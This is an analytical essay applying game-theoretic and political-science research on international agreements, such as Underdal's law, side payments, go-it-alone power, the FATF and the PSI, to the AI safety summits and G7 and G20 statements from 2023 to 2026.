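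The limit of three comes from the shape of these particular costs and benefits. Barrett (1998), in *A Theory of International Cooperation*, found that 200 countries can sustain full cooperation on some problems, but even three cannot on others. Finus (2008), in *Game Theoretic Research on the Design of International Environmental Agreements*, explains that the standard model also assumes that anyone may join, that there is only one agreement and that members always comply. Cooperation would be harder still if members were tempted to cheat after joining.

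An agreement that leaves something out may keep more members. Harstad's *Free-riding, Participation, Coalitions* finds the usual small coalition when an agreement fixes both emissions and investment in green technology, but the coalition can be much larger when the agreement fixes only emissions. If a member drops out, the rest sign a short-term agreement while they wait for it to return. Short-term agreements discourage investment, because a country with better technology will have to promise more in the next round of talks. The lower investment would also hurt the country that dropped out, which gives members a reason to stay.

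### A leader and a follower

Barrett's parties are identical. In a two-party example with a dominant member, the follower has b and c equal to 1, and the leader has the same costs but values total effort three times as much. If they act separately, the leader makes an effort of 3 and the follower 1, for a total of 4. The leader gets 3 × 4 − 3²/2 = 7.5, and the follower gets 4 − 1²/2 = 3.5.

Together they value each unit of effort at 4, so the standard that maximises their combined payoff is an effort of 4 each. The leader then gets 3 × 8 − 4²/2 = 16, while the follower gets 8 − 4²/2 = 0. The follower will refuse unless the leader pays it more than 3.5. The leader gains 8.5 from the agreement before any payment, so it still benefits if it pays less than that. A payment of 6 splits the gain evenly.

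| Arrangement | Leader | Follower | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each acts separately | 7.5 | 3.5 | 11 |
| Both make an effort of 4, no payment | 16 | 0 | 16 |
| Both make an effort of 4, leader pays 6 | 10 | 6 | 16 |
| Leader makes an effort of 4, follower 2, no payment | 10 | 4 | 14 |

Lowering the standard doesn't solve the problem. If both members have to make the same effort and no money changes hands, the follower's highest possible payoff is 2, when each makes an effort of 2. Without an agreement, it already gets 3.5 because it benefits from the leader's effort. The follower, as the least willing member, would therefore reject any common standard.

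In the last row, the leader promises 4 and the follower only 2, and both do better than they would alone, even without a payment. Unequal duties can thus replace some of the money. Each would still gain a little by cheating, since the leader would get 10.5 by going back to 3 and the follower 4.5 by going back to 1. They would need some way to check on each other.

Most research on larger groups of unequal parties finds that payments matter. Diamantoudi, Sartzetakis and Strantza (2018) let countries differ in how much pollution harms them, and found that without payments any stable coalition was very small. *Asymmetries in international environmental agreements* (Pavlova and de Zeeuw, 2012) also lets countries differ in what they gain from polluting, and finds that large coalitions are then possible, but only if they include countries that suffer little from pollution and gain a lot from causing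 it. These countries contribute hardly anything, so including them adds little. A small coalition of countries that contribute more can achieve more.

Payments can turn inequality into an advantage, because those who gain most can compensate those who gain least. *The anti-paradox of cooperation* (Finus and McGinty, 2019) found that many kinds of inequality allow everyone to cooperate when payments are possible, and that very lopsided ones help most. It also found that full cooperation can survive without payments if the parties that benefit most have the lowest costs. Caparrós and Finus (2016) studied problems in which the weakest contribution determines the result for everyone, as may be true of securing AI models against theft. They found that unequal parties failed to cooperate without payments, but that a well-designed payment scheme could keep all of them in the agreement.

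### What could serve as payment in AI

A dominant member can offer reluctant members some of what makes it dominant in return for their agreement. The US government can offer chips, and a leading lab can offer early access to its models. Governments can also give companies contracts, permits for data centres or relief from conflicting state laws. Smaller countries may want help setting up a testing institute, or a share of the computing power in someone else's data centre.

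Some of these would work better than others. A follower could take a shipment of chips and then stop complying, whereas a supplier can cut off access to a model that runs on its own servers. Chips also increase what the follower can build, so providing them may add to the danger that the agreement was meant to reduce. Rented computing power and hosted models are safer on both counts, though a follower that wants independence from the leader will value them less.

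The leader also has to know how reluctant the follower is. In the example, the follower would accept slightly more than 3.5 but has good reason to hold out for 8. A government that would have tested its models anyway can pretend otherwise and ask for chips in return. Economists usually avoid this problem by assuming that each party knows what the others would gain or lose.

### Pledge and review in the laboratory

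If nobody will pay reluctant members to accept more, a group can let each member choose its own promise and have the others comment on it. The Paris climate agreement of 2015 works this way, and so do promises by AI companies to write and publish their own safety policies. Supporters hope that members will do more than the minimum because they want to look good.

In *An Experimental Investigation into ‘Pledge and Review’ in Climate Negotiations* (2016), Barrett and Dannenberg tested this on 195 students in groups of five. Each student had five chips worth €0.10 each and fifteen worth €1 each, and could keep or contribute them. Every contributed chip paid €0.05 to each member of the group. If the group contributed 50 or fewer of its 100 chips, each member lost €20. Each chip beyond 50 reduced the chance of that loss by two percentage points.

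Contributing an expensive chip above the threshold was therefore worth €0.45 to its owner, counting the lower risk, and €2.25 to the group. Since the chip cost €1, each student did best by keeping it, although the group did best if everyone contributed everything. The students first proposed targets for the group, and the median proposal became the target. They then announced individual pledges. Neither the target nor the pledges were binding. Finally, they contributed in two stages and could see what everyone had given.

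In some sessions the students also graded each other on the German school scale from 1 to 6. They did this before contributing, between the two stages, or after the second stage. The grades were public but had no effect on anyone's earnings.

Review affected what people proposed and pledged more than what they contributed. Grading before or after the contributions raised proposals for the group's target by about 13 chips. Pledges were also higher with review, mainly because people pledged more when the target was higher. Contributions barely changed when grading came before or between the two stages. When it came at the end, they were 19% higher than without review, and the average probability of the loss fell from 84% to 62%, but this difference could be due to chance. With or without review, average pledges fell short of the target and average contributions fell short of the pledges.

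Nearly everyone who gave a lot had promised a lot, so high pledges had some value. But many people promised a lot and gave little, and one or two early free riders usually spoiled a group's result because the others then cut back. Only 11 of the 39 groups contributed at least 75 chips. Barrett and Dannenberg conclude that review does no harm and should be combined with something stronger.

A later experiment in Singapore separates compliance from depth more clearly because it includes groups with no agreement. *Decentralized voluntary agreements do not reduce emissions in a climate change experiment* (Del Ponte, Masiliūnas and Lim, 2025) reports on 371 people who played in groups of three. Producing more earned players more money but raised the chance of a disaster that would wipe out a player's earnings for the round. In some groups, members could pledge to limit their production, vote on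 the pledges and then decide whether to join the agreement.

Participation was 85%, and players kept their pledges 90% of the time, but only a third of the pledges were below what the player had been producing before. Average production was 23.6 units with pledges and 23.5 without, while the best level for the group was 19.2. Fines for breaking a pledge raised compliance to 98% but did not reduce production, since players could avoid the fines by promising little or not taking part. High compliance therefore did not show that the agreements worked, which is close to what Downs and colleagues suspected of treaties.

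### The Proliferation Security Initiative

The Proliferation Security Initiative, which the United States launched in 2003, shows how a dominant member can build a large group by asking for little. A few months earlier, Spanish forces had stopped the *So San*, a ship carrying North Korean missiles to Yemen, but had to let it go because no law allowed anyone to seize the cargo. The initiative left that gap open, since members are asked to stop such shipments only as far as national and international law already permit. Members also promise to "seriously consider" letting others board ships that fly their flags.

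Endorsing the principles creates no new legal duty, which helps explain why more than 100 states have done so. China has not endorsed even this mild text, and has questioned whether such interceptions are legal. Its cooperation would matter a great deal for intercepting shipments from North Korea.

Governments keep most of the initiative's operations secret, so its achievements are hard to judge. Condoleezza Rice, then the US secretary of state, said in 2005 that the United States and ten partners had cooperated on 11 successful efforts in nine months, but gave few details. The best-known case is the *BBC China*, a German-owned ship that was diverted to Italy in October 2003 while carrying centrifuge parts to Libya. American officials presented this as a success for the initiative, although a former US official later said it was a separate operation. Libya gave up its nuclear programme that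 December, after talks that had begun before the seizure.

The group may still have been useful. Its members hold exercises together, so their navies and customs officers know whom to call when a suspicious ship appears. The exercises can make it easier for governments to act if they want to, but don't oblige them to.

The United States got deeper commitments by negotiating with countries one at a time. It signed binding ship-boarding agreements with 11 countries, including Liberia and Panama, which register a large share of the world's merchant fleet. Under some of these, American forces may board a ship if the other government doesn't reply to a request within a few hours. An AI group could work the same way, with a mild text for everyone and stricter agreements between the dominant member and the few countries or companies that matter most for a given risk.

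### Ways beyond the minimum

Many people who accept Underdal's reasoning conclude that the group should start small. The political scientist David Victor argued for this in *Global Warming Gridlock* (2011). A handful of large emitters would each offer to do more if the others did too, and would admit new members as cooperation deepened, much as trade negotiators had done since the 1940s. Downs and colleagues had suggested something similar, though they did not know whether governments have to choose between deep cooperation and broad membership. In their account, a group can exclude states that would often break a strict rule, and the remaining members can then set and enforce a higher standard.

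A small group still has to deal with free riders outside it. The economist William Nordhaus proposed in 2015 that members of a "climate club" agree on a minimum price for carbon and charge a tariff on all imports from countries that stay out. In his simulations, only coalitions that cut emissions very little were stable without penalties. Modest tariffs could hold a large club together, though this was harder at higher carbon prices. Barrett and Dannenberg likewise argue that a climate club needs selective incentives, because it cannot exclude outsiders from the benefits of a better climate.

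In AI, the equivalent of the tariff might be a refusal to sell chips, or a rule that governments may use only models from participating companies. Such penalties work only if outsiders want to trade with the club. They could also push excluded countries to build their own supply chains, which would leave the threat with little effect.

The best evidence that a group can start with weak commitments and strengthen them comes from the treaties on the ozone layer. The Vienna Convention of 1985 committed governments to joint research and regular meetings but did not limit any chemical. Downs and colleagues cite research suggesting that the first version of the Montreal Protocol, agreed two years later, mostly recorded cuts that polluters were already prepared to make. But in 1990 its members agreed to phase out the main ozone-destroying chemicals and set up a fund to pay poorer countries' costs.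 The protocol also restricted trade with countries that stayed out. Those provisions and the arrival of affordable substitutes probably did more than the early meetings alone could have. The UN climate convention of 1992 also started with a mild text and regular meetings, but it has been much less successful.

Theoretical work also gives some support to gradual deepening. Colombo, Labrecciosa and Long (2021), in *A Dynamic Analysis of International Environmental Agreements under Partial Cooperation*, assume that members take only part of each other's benefit into account. Such an agreement requires less of each member, and in their model it can attract many members and grow over time.

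Willing members can also go further without waiting for the rest. In 1985, five of the European Community's ten members agreed to remove the border checks between them, in what became the Schengen area, and most of the others joined later. The five could do this because they enjoyed the benefit themselves and the countries that stayed out did them little harm. A lab that delays a model for stricter tests has a harder choice, because its competitors may take its customers.

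Some people also defend shallow agreements without expecting them to change conduct directly. Rivals who have never discussed AI risk need to agree on what the words mean and find out whom to talk to, and an easy promise may show them whether the other side keeps its word. But keeping an easy promise is weak evidence that a party would keep a difficult one. Barrett and Dannenberg also note that some non-binding arrangements reduced cooperation in other experiments, because they gave people one more reason to feel let down.

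### When the least willing member is also the dominant one

Most of these remedies assume that the reluctant party is small enough for the others to compensate, punish or ignore. Suppose the roles in the two-party example are reversed, so that the dominant party cares less about safety. The smaller party would gain by offering up to 8.5 to bring it in, but that gain is a lower risk of disaster, which the smaller party can't hand over as cash. It would have to offer chips, money or market access that the dominant party wants and doesn't already have, and almost by definition a smaller party has little of that.

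The other members can leave the dominant party out if the agreement is still worth having without it. The Kyoto Protocol came into force without the United States, but it could not limit American emissions. Similarly, governments could agree on strict tests for frontier models, but the tests would miss most of the risk if most of those models came from companies in a country that had refused to take part. Members with large markets could require the tests as a condition of sale, although that would not cover models that a company used only internally.

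Pressure sometimes works on a reluctant member. In the 1980s Britain was the least ambitious party in European talks on pollution from large power stations, where every government had a veto. Other governments isolated Britain by compensating its former allies, and it eventually made concessions. Hovi and Sprinz stress that a country with a veto in such an institution has to decide whether it is willing to keep resisting alone. Britain needed the same governments' support on many other decisions, whereas the dominant member of an informal group can usually disappoint the others without serious consequences.

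The dominant member may therefore get a text that requires nothing new of it. But even a dominant member with little interest in safety might prefer a demanding agreement to an empty one if the rules would burden its competitors more than itself.

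## The case that the dominant member writes the rules for itself

The third view of these groups is that the dominant member writes the rules to suit itself but still needs the others to sign them.

### How a party can join willingly and still lose

The political scientist Lloyd Gruber set out an unsettling version of this argument in *Ruling the World* (2000). He pointed out that a party may voluntarily sign an agreement that leaves it worse off than before anyone proposed it, because the party expects to do even worse by staying out.

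In an invented example, a leader and an outsider each have 5 before any group exists. The leader then forms a group with some other parties.

| Situation | Leader | Outsider |
|---|---|---|
| No group | 5 | 5 |
| Group forms, outsider stays out | 7 | 2 |
| Group forms, outsider joins | 8 | 3 |

The outsider would prefer the 5 it had before the group formed, but the leader and its partners prefer to keep the group. The outsider joins without being threatened, because it gets 3 inside the group and only 2 outside. Gruber called the leader's advantage "go-it-alone power". The leader has this advantage only if it gains from the group even when the outsider refuses to join. If the leader got only 4 in a group without the outsider, it would do better to disband the group after a refusal. An outsider that knew this could refuse and keep its 5.

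In the earlier bargaining example, the smaller party's outside option was fixed, so any deal it accepted had to leave it at least as well off as before. Here the leader worsens that option before bargaining starts. The two parties end up with 11 between them instead of 10, so someone who looked only at the total would call the agreement a success.

One of Gruber's main cases was the North American Free Trade Agreement. In his account, Mexico's leaders would have preferred no change, but they could not undo the free-trade agreement that the United States had already made with Canada in 1988. The creation of the WTO fits the argument even better. Steinberg describes how the United States and the European Community left the old trade agreement, the GATT, for the new organisation, whose members had to accept all its rules, including strict ones on patents. A developing country that refused would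 have lost its guaranteed access to the world's two largest markets.

Such cases are hard to judge because nobody can observe how the joiner would have fared if the group had never existed. Mexico's government asked for its agreement, and may have wanted it for reasons of its own. Rosecrance, in *Has Realism Become Cost-Benefit Analysis?*, credits Gruber with a new insight into why states join institutions, but rejects his explanation of why institutions have become stronger and more numerous. Still, Gruber's logic is sound, and it could apply to a small AI developer whose customers came to expect models that the government had reviewed. The developer might be worse off than before the reviews began, whether or not it took part in them.

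### Power over which agreement the group chooses

Stephen Krasner made a milder argument, that everyone gains from an agreement but the stronger party decides which agreement they make. Suppose two governments test the same product by different methods, and each gets a payoff of 1. If both use the leader's method, the leader gets 4 and the follower gets 2. If both use the follower's method, the follower gets 4 and the leader gets 2. Both governments do better with either shared method than with separate ones, so they only disagree about which to use.

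Hasenclever, Mayer and Rittberger, in a survey of research on international regimes, list three ways Krasner thought a state could use its power here. It can keep some parties out of the negotiations, set the rules of the game (for example by moving first), or use threats and promises to change what the others gain from each option. Moving first works if the leader adopts its own method and the follower believes it won't change course. The follower then has to choose between payoffs of 2 and 1.

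Cheating is not a serious problem here, because a party that secretly returned to its old method would lose by doing so. The group therefore needs much less verification than countries that have agreed to cut tariffs. A common format for reporting AI accidents would be this kind of agreement, but a promise to delay a profitable model would not.

Krasner's follower ends up 1 better off than it was without an agreement, while Gruber's outsider ends up 2 worse off. The two may look identical to an observer, since both sign and neither has much reason to leave. To tell them apart, the observer has to find out what each would have had if the leader had done nothing.

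### Large markets and regulatory standards

In regulation, much of this power comes from the size of a government's home market. The political scientist Daniel Drezner argued this in his book *All Politics Is Global*, which he summarised in an essay for Cato Unbound (2007). Multinational companies prefer to follow one set of rules everywhere, so they tend to adopt the rules of their largest market and spread them. Drezner therefore defines the great powers as governments whose markets are large enough for them to make rules instead of following those of other governments. When he wrote the book, he counted only the United States and the European Union.

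Drezner calls agreement among the great powers a "necessary and sufficient condition" for effective global rules. If most other states agree, a broad organisation or a private body can run the system. If they resist, the great powers can set the standards in a club of like-minded states and then press everyone else to adopt them. After the financial crises of the 1990s, for example, America and Europe wanted stricter financial standards, which would have been expensive for banks in developing countries. Rich countries had most of the votes in the IMF and World Bank, but both institutions had strong habits of consensus, so America and Europe worked through a smaller group, the Financial Stability Forum.

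When the great powers disagree, they may promote rival standards. This happened with genetically modified food, where neither America nor Europe could change the other's policy and the remaining countries split between them. They may also sign a vague global text that nobody enforces, which Drezner calls "sham" governance. Or they may make no agreement at all, if changing their rules would cost more than a common standard is worth. Drezner gives the example of electrical sockets in a later chapter, *Why Global Platform Governance Is a Sham*. Travellers would like a single type, but rewiring a country costs far more than buying adapters.

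Under this theory, the rules a dominant member writes to serve itself can still be demanding. If the government of the largest market prefers high standards, companies may follow them worldwide, and if it prefers low ones, other governments may lower theirs to compete.

Drezner now counts China as a great power and thinks that no global economic rules can work without its support. He expected global rules on online content to be a sham because China, America and Europe want such different things. If the same reasoning holds for AI, the three could easily agree on a broad declaration, but more demanding rules would have to come from a smaller club. AI safety may be different because a serious accident would hurt all three, which might give them more to agree on than they have on censorship.

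### Formal rules in ordinary times

Stone describes a trade between strong and weak members in which the strong one leaves the formal rules alone until it has a great deal at stake. It then uses informal power, getting results outside the normal channels. A powerful government has better information and can quickly reach the people in charge. Others also tend to defer to it unless their own important interests are at stake.

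Stone's main example in *Controlling Institutions* is the IMF. He describes its executive board as weak and its management as strong, which gives the United States a back channel. Under his model, the United States seeks exceptions to the Fund's lending rules only for countries that matter to it, and only when they urgently need money. He tested this against the Fund's own records of the conditions it set for borrowers and which of those it later changed or waived. He also examined five financial crises, including Mexico's in 1994–95 and Russia's in 1998. He concluded that the Fund had become so tilted towards American preferences that it had lost much of its legitimacy in the developing world.

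The weaker members put up with this as long as belonging to the organisation, with all its unfairness, is better than leaving, which limits how far the strong member can go. Interference also harms the strong member, mostly through bad publicity, and this keeps it from interfering routinely.

This makes the dominant member's influence hard to detect. Someone who studied the organisation in quiet years would see it following its rules and might conclude that the rules determined its decisions. Similarly, seeing a government review ten ordinary AI models by the agreed procedure is weak evidence that it would do the same with an eleventh that it badly wanted for its own military. Stone expects more informality where power is very uneven and the leader's interests change quickly, and both are true of AI. But a group with hardly any formal rules may have nothing to override, and its leader can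 reinterpret the promise instead.

### Tools for tilting the rules

A dominant member can often get the text it wants without winning an argument over it. From the early 1970s to the end of the 1990s, the G7 countries set much of the agenda for the IMF and for trade talks. Stone writes that the United States had substantial control over the G7's own agenda and that the other members deferred to its proposals. The United States could also threaten to move a discussion to a smaller or larger group. It made a similar move with the European Union over internet governance. The International Telecommunication Union, where every country has a vote, looked like a problem, so they supported a new private body, ICANN, to manage internet addresses.

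Choosing a group's members can produce agreement before the first meeting. Italy owed its place in the G7 to France, and Canada owed its to the United States. Stone says both countries' diplomacy reflected their interest in keeping the group valuable to its major members. A government in that position has good reason to limit its objections.

A rule's definitions can determine who bears its burden. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 allows only "nuclear-weapon states" to keep nuclear weapons, and defines these as states that had exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967, which five countries had done. India tested its first device in 1974, so it could have joined only by giving up nuclear weapons. A definition of a frontier model could similarly exempt one company if its threshold for computing power fell just above that company's products. Critics of the leading AI labs suspect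 them of wanting rules that would shut out smaller rivals.

A leader that controls something the others need gets another chance if it loses the first argument. In 2001, after a campaign by health charities, WTO members declared that patent rules should leave governments room to protect public health. The United States then negotiated stricter patent rules than the WTO's in free-trade agreements with individual countries. Those countries wanted better access to the American market, and accepting the stricter rules was one of the conditions.

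Finally, the leader can exempt itself. The United States did more than any other country to create the GATT, but in 1955 the other members gave it an open-ended waiver for its restrictions on farm imports. The waiver made it harder for the United States to complain when others protected their own farmers, and trade rules had little effect on agriculture for decades.

### The Financial Action Task Force

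The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) used several of these tools together. The G7 set it up in 1989, initially for one year, to fight the laundering of drug money. It has a small secretariat but no treaty, and its standards are not legally binding. Its members, most of them rich countries, wrote 40 recommendations on matters such as what banks should know about their customers and when they should report a suspicious payment.

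FATF members at first rejected the idea of a blacklist and relied on reviewing one another. But in June 2000, after examining 31 countries and territories, they published a list of 15 that they called non-cooperative. *Blacklisting*, an account of the early reactions, lists the 15, which included the Bahamas, Israel, Liechtenstein, Panama, the Philippines and Russia. None of the 15 belonged to the FATF, so none had helped to write the standards.

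By early October, seven of the listed governments had already passed new laws, according to Money Laundering Bulletin's *Not so non-co-operative now*. The FATF kept all 15 on the list anyway, because it wanted evidence that the laws were working. It listed 23 places in all and removed the last of them in 2006. By then, Russia had become a member of the FATF. Most of the world's other governments have since joined regional versions of the FATF and promised to meet its standards.

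Researchers disagree about why the list had this effect. *Blacklists, Market Enforcement, and the Global Regime to Combat Terrorist Financing* (Morse 2019) found that international banks moved money away from listed countries, and that listing significantly increased the number of states with laws against financing terrorism. In this account, the FATF didn't need the power to punish listed countries because banks and investors punished them.

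Case-Ruchala and Nance (2021), in *FATF Blacklists Don't Work the Way You Think They Do*, question that mechanism. The completed research used fuller data on the lists and found no link between being listed and any of four financial flows: international bank lending, purchases of shares and bonds, direct investment by foreign companies, and World Bank aid. Banks have many official lists to check, some of which contradict one another, and they can buy detailed information about individual clients, which is more useful to them than a warning about a whole country. Governments may therefore have changed their laws because they expected a punishment that rarely came. If so, a dominant group can get compliance from a threat that everyone believes, at least while the threat remains untested.

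The effect on behaviour is more doubtful than the effect on laws. Case-Ruchala and Nance describe much of the compliance as ceremonial. Governments adopt the rules without making sure that banks apply them, and banks change their procedures without checking whether less dirty money gets through. Michael Findley, Daniel Nielson and Jason Sharman tested compliance by posing as customers and writing to thousands of company-formation firms around the world to ask for a company whose owner would be hard to trace. Many firms were willing to help without proper identification. Firms in tax havens followed the international rules more often than firms in rich countries such as the United States and Britain.

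That result suggests that the countries behind the standards were not applying them very well at home. The FATF's 2016 assessment gave the United States the lowest possible grade on identifying the real owners of companies. The United States has never been on the list. A country can fail one recommendation without being listed, and the United States did well on many others, but the FATF had criticised offshore centres for the same weakness.

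The FATF is strong evidence that a small group can change the laws of countries that had no say in its rules, but weaker evidence that the group did so only for its own benefit. Money laundering makes it easier for corrupt officials to steal from poor countries as well as rich ones, so some people in the listed countries probably gained from laws that their governments passed reluctantly.

### Why a leader might hold back

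The political scientist John Ikenberry offers a reason to expect less selfish rules. In *After Victory* (2001), he argued that leading states often practised "strategic restraint" after major wars, when they were unusually free to impose their wishes. They accepted limits on their own power so that others would consent to an order that might last.

Suppose a leader can take 8 units of benefit today by dictating the terms, but expects to get only 2 later, when it is weaker and the others resent it. If it accepts fair rules now, it gets 6 in both periods, or 12 instead of 10. The weaker states also gain, because they no longer have to fear that the leader will dominate or abandon them. In Ikenberry's account, the United States bound itself to its allies after 1945 through NATO and the new economic institutions. The allies got a say in its decisions, and it needed less force to lead them.

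The others have to believe that the dominant member's restraint will last. Ikenberry thought that institutions made restraint hard to abandon, and that a democracy's open politics let allies see its plans and lobby against them. An informal group offers much less reassurance, since a member can leave at any time. Even a treaty may not be enough. The United States accepted binding rulings from the WTO's appeals body for more than twenty years, then blocked the appointment of new judges until, in December 2019, too few remained to hear a case.

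The argument also assumes that the leader expects its advantage to shrink. Stone similarly expects the United States to need to show more restraint as its power declines, because other countries will have less reason to put up with its interference. But a government or company that expects AI to widen its lead has less to gain from building goodwill now. A leader that is unsure whether it will stay ahead has the best reason to accept rules that would protect it if it fell behind.

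### What smaller members can change

Drezner thinks small states and campaigners affect how negotiations proceed but seldom how they end. If they block something in one organisation, the great powers take it to another. The governance scholar Ann Florini replied in Cato Unbound that he had a useful point but badly overstated it.

Some of the best evidence for Florini comes from arms control. Ireland promoted the idea of a non-proliferation treaty at the United Nations years before the United States and the Soviet Union presented a draft. Mexico and other states without nuclear weapons then pressed for a promise of disarmament and got one, although it only obliges the nuclear powers to negotiate in good faith. In 1976 Sweden proposed a group of scientists to study how countries could detect nuclear tests. The group spent two decades designing and testing a network of earthquake sensors, and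 governments used its work when they agreed on a monitoring system for the 1996 test-ban treaty. Sweden's expertise gave it influence over verification that its military power could not have.

Hosts and drafters can also refuse to accommodate the strongest country. Austria wrote the first drafts of the 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel landmines, and Norway hosted the final negotiations. The United States asked for changes, including an exception for its mines in Korea. The other governments refused and kept their strict text, and the United States didn't sign. Russia and China stayed out as well.

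Voting rules sometimes help weaker members. Radio signals interfere with one another if countries don't coordinate, so even technologically advanced states needed an agreement on who could use which frequencies. Each country had one vote in the telecommunication union, so the advanced states could not completely ignore poorer countries' demands. They had also accepted some egalitarian principles there, thinking that only the detailed rules would matter. Hasenclever and colleagues report from a study of satellite communications that poorer countries later rallied around these principles. But the same study found that reform would not have happened if those countries had not also gained material power.

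Countries that did not help write a standard still have some choice in how they use it. *Regulatory interdependence in global finance* (2020) found that regulators in developing countries responded to international banking standards in very different ways. Outside pressure limited their choices but also gave some people in those countries a chance to pursue their own aims. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) goes further and predicts that any new international order will come from middle powers, regional bodies, networks of officials, companies and campaigners, because the major powers are abandoning the old one. So far, though, smaller states have often added principles, technical methods and procedures to a text but have rarely made a dominant state accept a large burden.

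### Those who bear the risk and have no seat

Some people would object that a dominant member has no right to write rules for everyone, even excellent ones. An accident with advanced AI could harm people in countries that have no frontier developers and were not invited to the talks. In *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), a United Nations advisory body examined seven prominent AI initiatives outside the UN. Seven countries took part in all of them, and 118 took part in none. China has also objected to exclusive groupings.

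The objection is partly about fairness, since people normally expect a say in decisions that could seriously harm them. It is also practical, because governments outside the group may know about dangers that the members overlook, such as models that behave less safely in languages their developers rarely test. Governments that had no part in writing the rules may also apply them half-heartedly, as many seem to have done with the FATF's.

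Defenders of small groups reply that large ones are slow and agree on less. The WTO began its Doha round of trade talks in 2001 with well over a hundred members. Developing countries, led by Brazil, India and China, wanted changes to farm trade before they would discuss much else. The rich countries blocked those changes, and the talks stalled. Governments that wanted trade deals made them with one or a few partners instead. If AI develops much faster than trade law, a group that takes ten years to agree may write rules for obsolete technology.

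This reply is stronger for urgent technical work than for questions of who should benefit or how much risk is acceptable. A few capable governments can agree on how to test a model for dangerous knowledge of biology without consulting everyone, but they have a weaker claim to decide what level of danger the rest of the world should tolerate. A universal group doesn't fully solve that problem either, because many governments don't represent their own people well.

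A common compromise is for a small group to start and admit others later. The Financial Stability Forum took in the rest of the G20 in 2009, after the financial crisis, and became the Financial Stability Board. The FATF admitted China in 2007 and India in 2010. Both countries gained a say in future revisions, but they first had to commit to recommendations that other governments had written.

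## Whether governments' AI statements have gone beyond the minimum

Since 2023, many of the same governments have signed a series of joint statements on AI, under different hosts and two very different American administrations. These statements are a useful test of Underdal's law. If the law holds, each statement should contain only what every signatory already accepted. They should also get weaker when an important member becomes less willing, and stronger when that member stays out.

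### From Bletchley to New Delhi

Britain convened the first summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023 and invited China, although some British politicians objected. All 28 countries and the EU endorsed the summit's declaration. They agreed that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", and resolved to identify shared risks, support research and develop their own policies. They did not promise to pass a law, test a model or stop one, and said their approaches might differ. They only "encouraged" companies to be open about how they measured and reduced dangerous capabilities.

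On the second day, ten of the countries and the EU met the leading companies and agreed that governments should help to test new models before and after release. China did not join this agreement. Britain thus got a mild text from everyone and a somewhat stronger one from a smaller group, much as the United States had done with the Proliferation Security Initiative.

South Korea and Britain convened the next summit in May 2024. The same ten countries and the EU signed the leaders' declaration, in which they supported the new government AI safety institutes and said they intended to cooperate on the science. A day later, ministers from 27 countries and the EU went further by agreeing to work out when a model's risk would count as severe, for instance because it could help somebody make a biological weapon, and to develop proposals in time for the next summit in France. China took part in the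 ministers' meeting but did not sign. Sixteen companies made separate pledges in Seoul.

Donald Trump was US president again when France hosted the Paris summit in February 2025, with India as co-chair. In the final statement, the signatories "noted" the voluntary commitments from the earlier summits and said they would keep addressing the risks of AI to reliable information. The statement included nothing on when a risk becomes severe. China signed it, but the United States and Britain refused. Kraus (2025) recounts in *Liberal Democracies Are Retreating From AI Safety* that JD Vance, the US vice president, used the summit to criticise "hand-wringing about safety".

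The British government gave a different reason from the American one, saying that the statement lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not deal properly with national security. Some critics suspected that Britain was simply following the United States. If Britain's explanation was sincere, the statement was too demanding for the United States and not demanding enough for Britain, which a simple scale from less to more ambitious doesn't allow for.

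Paris is also the best available test of what happens when the dominant member stays out. The more than 60 signatories no longer needed American consent, yet they agreed on less about dangerous models than ministers had in Seoul, where the United States took part. American reluctance therefore can't fully explain the weak text. The test is imperfect because France probably drafted the statement hoping the United States would sign, and the refusal came too late for a rewrite. China's and India's consent also mattered.

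India convened the New Delhi summit in February 2026. More than 80 countries, including the United States, Britain and China, endorsed the summit's declaration, which mostly concerned access to AI and its benefits. On safety, the signatories recognised the importance of secure systems and of voluntary measures by industry. They "took note" of several explicitly voluntary initiatives and left out the severe risks that ministers had discussed in Seoul.

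The United States had not become more willing to accept international rules. Michael Kratsios, the White House technology adviser, rejected global governance of AI outright at the same summit. His government could sign the declaration without changing that position. But India and many of the poorer countries present had their own reasons to talk about access instead of catastrophe, so it is unclear from the text how much they gave up to bring the Americans back.

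### The G7 before and after 2025

The G7 is smaller and its members are more politically alike, so it should find it easier to go beyond the minimum. Its Hiroshima code of conduct, which came out of a process Japan convened in 2023, is the most detailed of these texts. It covers testing models for biological threats and the ability to copy themselves, as well as cybersecurity and intellectual property. But nearly all of the work falls to companies. The governments "called on" developers to follow the code and later added a scheme for companies to report how they follow it.

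Kraus reports that Ben Buchanan, who advised the Biden White House on AI, said the code was "built heavily upon" promises that leading companies had already made to the White House. The code therefore contained few new commitments for those companies, though it may have contained more for developers in Japan or Europe that had made no such promises. This resembles Krasner's argument that all members gain from a common method but the strongest member chooses it.

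Canada hosted the 2025 summit, where leaders issued a Statement on AI for Prosperity. Kraus found that the word "safety" does not appear in it. The leaders promised to promote growth, meet AI's demand for energy and help small businesses adopt the technology. Their main worries were the strain on power grids and the risk that some people would miss out. They did not mention biological threats, which the Hiroshima code had covered less than two years earlier.

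Kraus considers the change of American administration a major cause of the summit's text, but not a sufficient one. Some of the other six governments had already become less keen on regulating AI. France had proposed extending the EU's AI Act to general-purpose models, then joined Germany and Italy in opposing such rules in late 2023, a year before the American election. By then France had a promising AI company, Mistral, whose co-founders included a former French minister who warned that compliance costs could kill the company. Canada, the summit's host, may also have wanted the text, since its new AI minister, Evan Solomon, had said shortly before the summit that the government would put less emphasis on warnings and regulation.

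When several members change their minds at once, the group can sign a weaker text without anyone using a veto. The final statement would look the same if Canada and France had wanted strict language but removed it to please the United States. Underdal's law predicts that members would give way like this, but there is little evidence that Canada and France did.

France hosted the 2026 summit at Évian. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports that the leaders adopted nine declarations, one of which called for a safer digital space for children. That declaration included commitments on designing products with safety in mind, chatbots suited to a user's age and joint action against AI-generated child abuse material. The leaders also discussed sharing information about AI incidents. In May, ministers had discussed updating the Hiroshima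 reporting scheme, but the leaders' texts did not mention the Hiroshima process.

Évian thus brought safety back for one group of users, children, whose protection the members already broadly supported. In May 2025, Trump had signed an American law against publishing sexual images of people without their consent, including AI-generated ones. The leaders chose a subject that didn't require any member to change its position much, and avoided the one that would have required the United States to do so.

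### A G20 text about holding back

The texts so far ask governments to do very little. In September 2026, the United States used the G20 to ask members not to create new institutions for governing AI. Stan (2026), in *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything*, reports that a White House official had announced this plan beforehand. Canada had indicated that it would argue for a balance between innovation and public safety.

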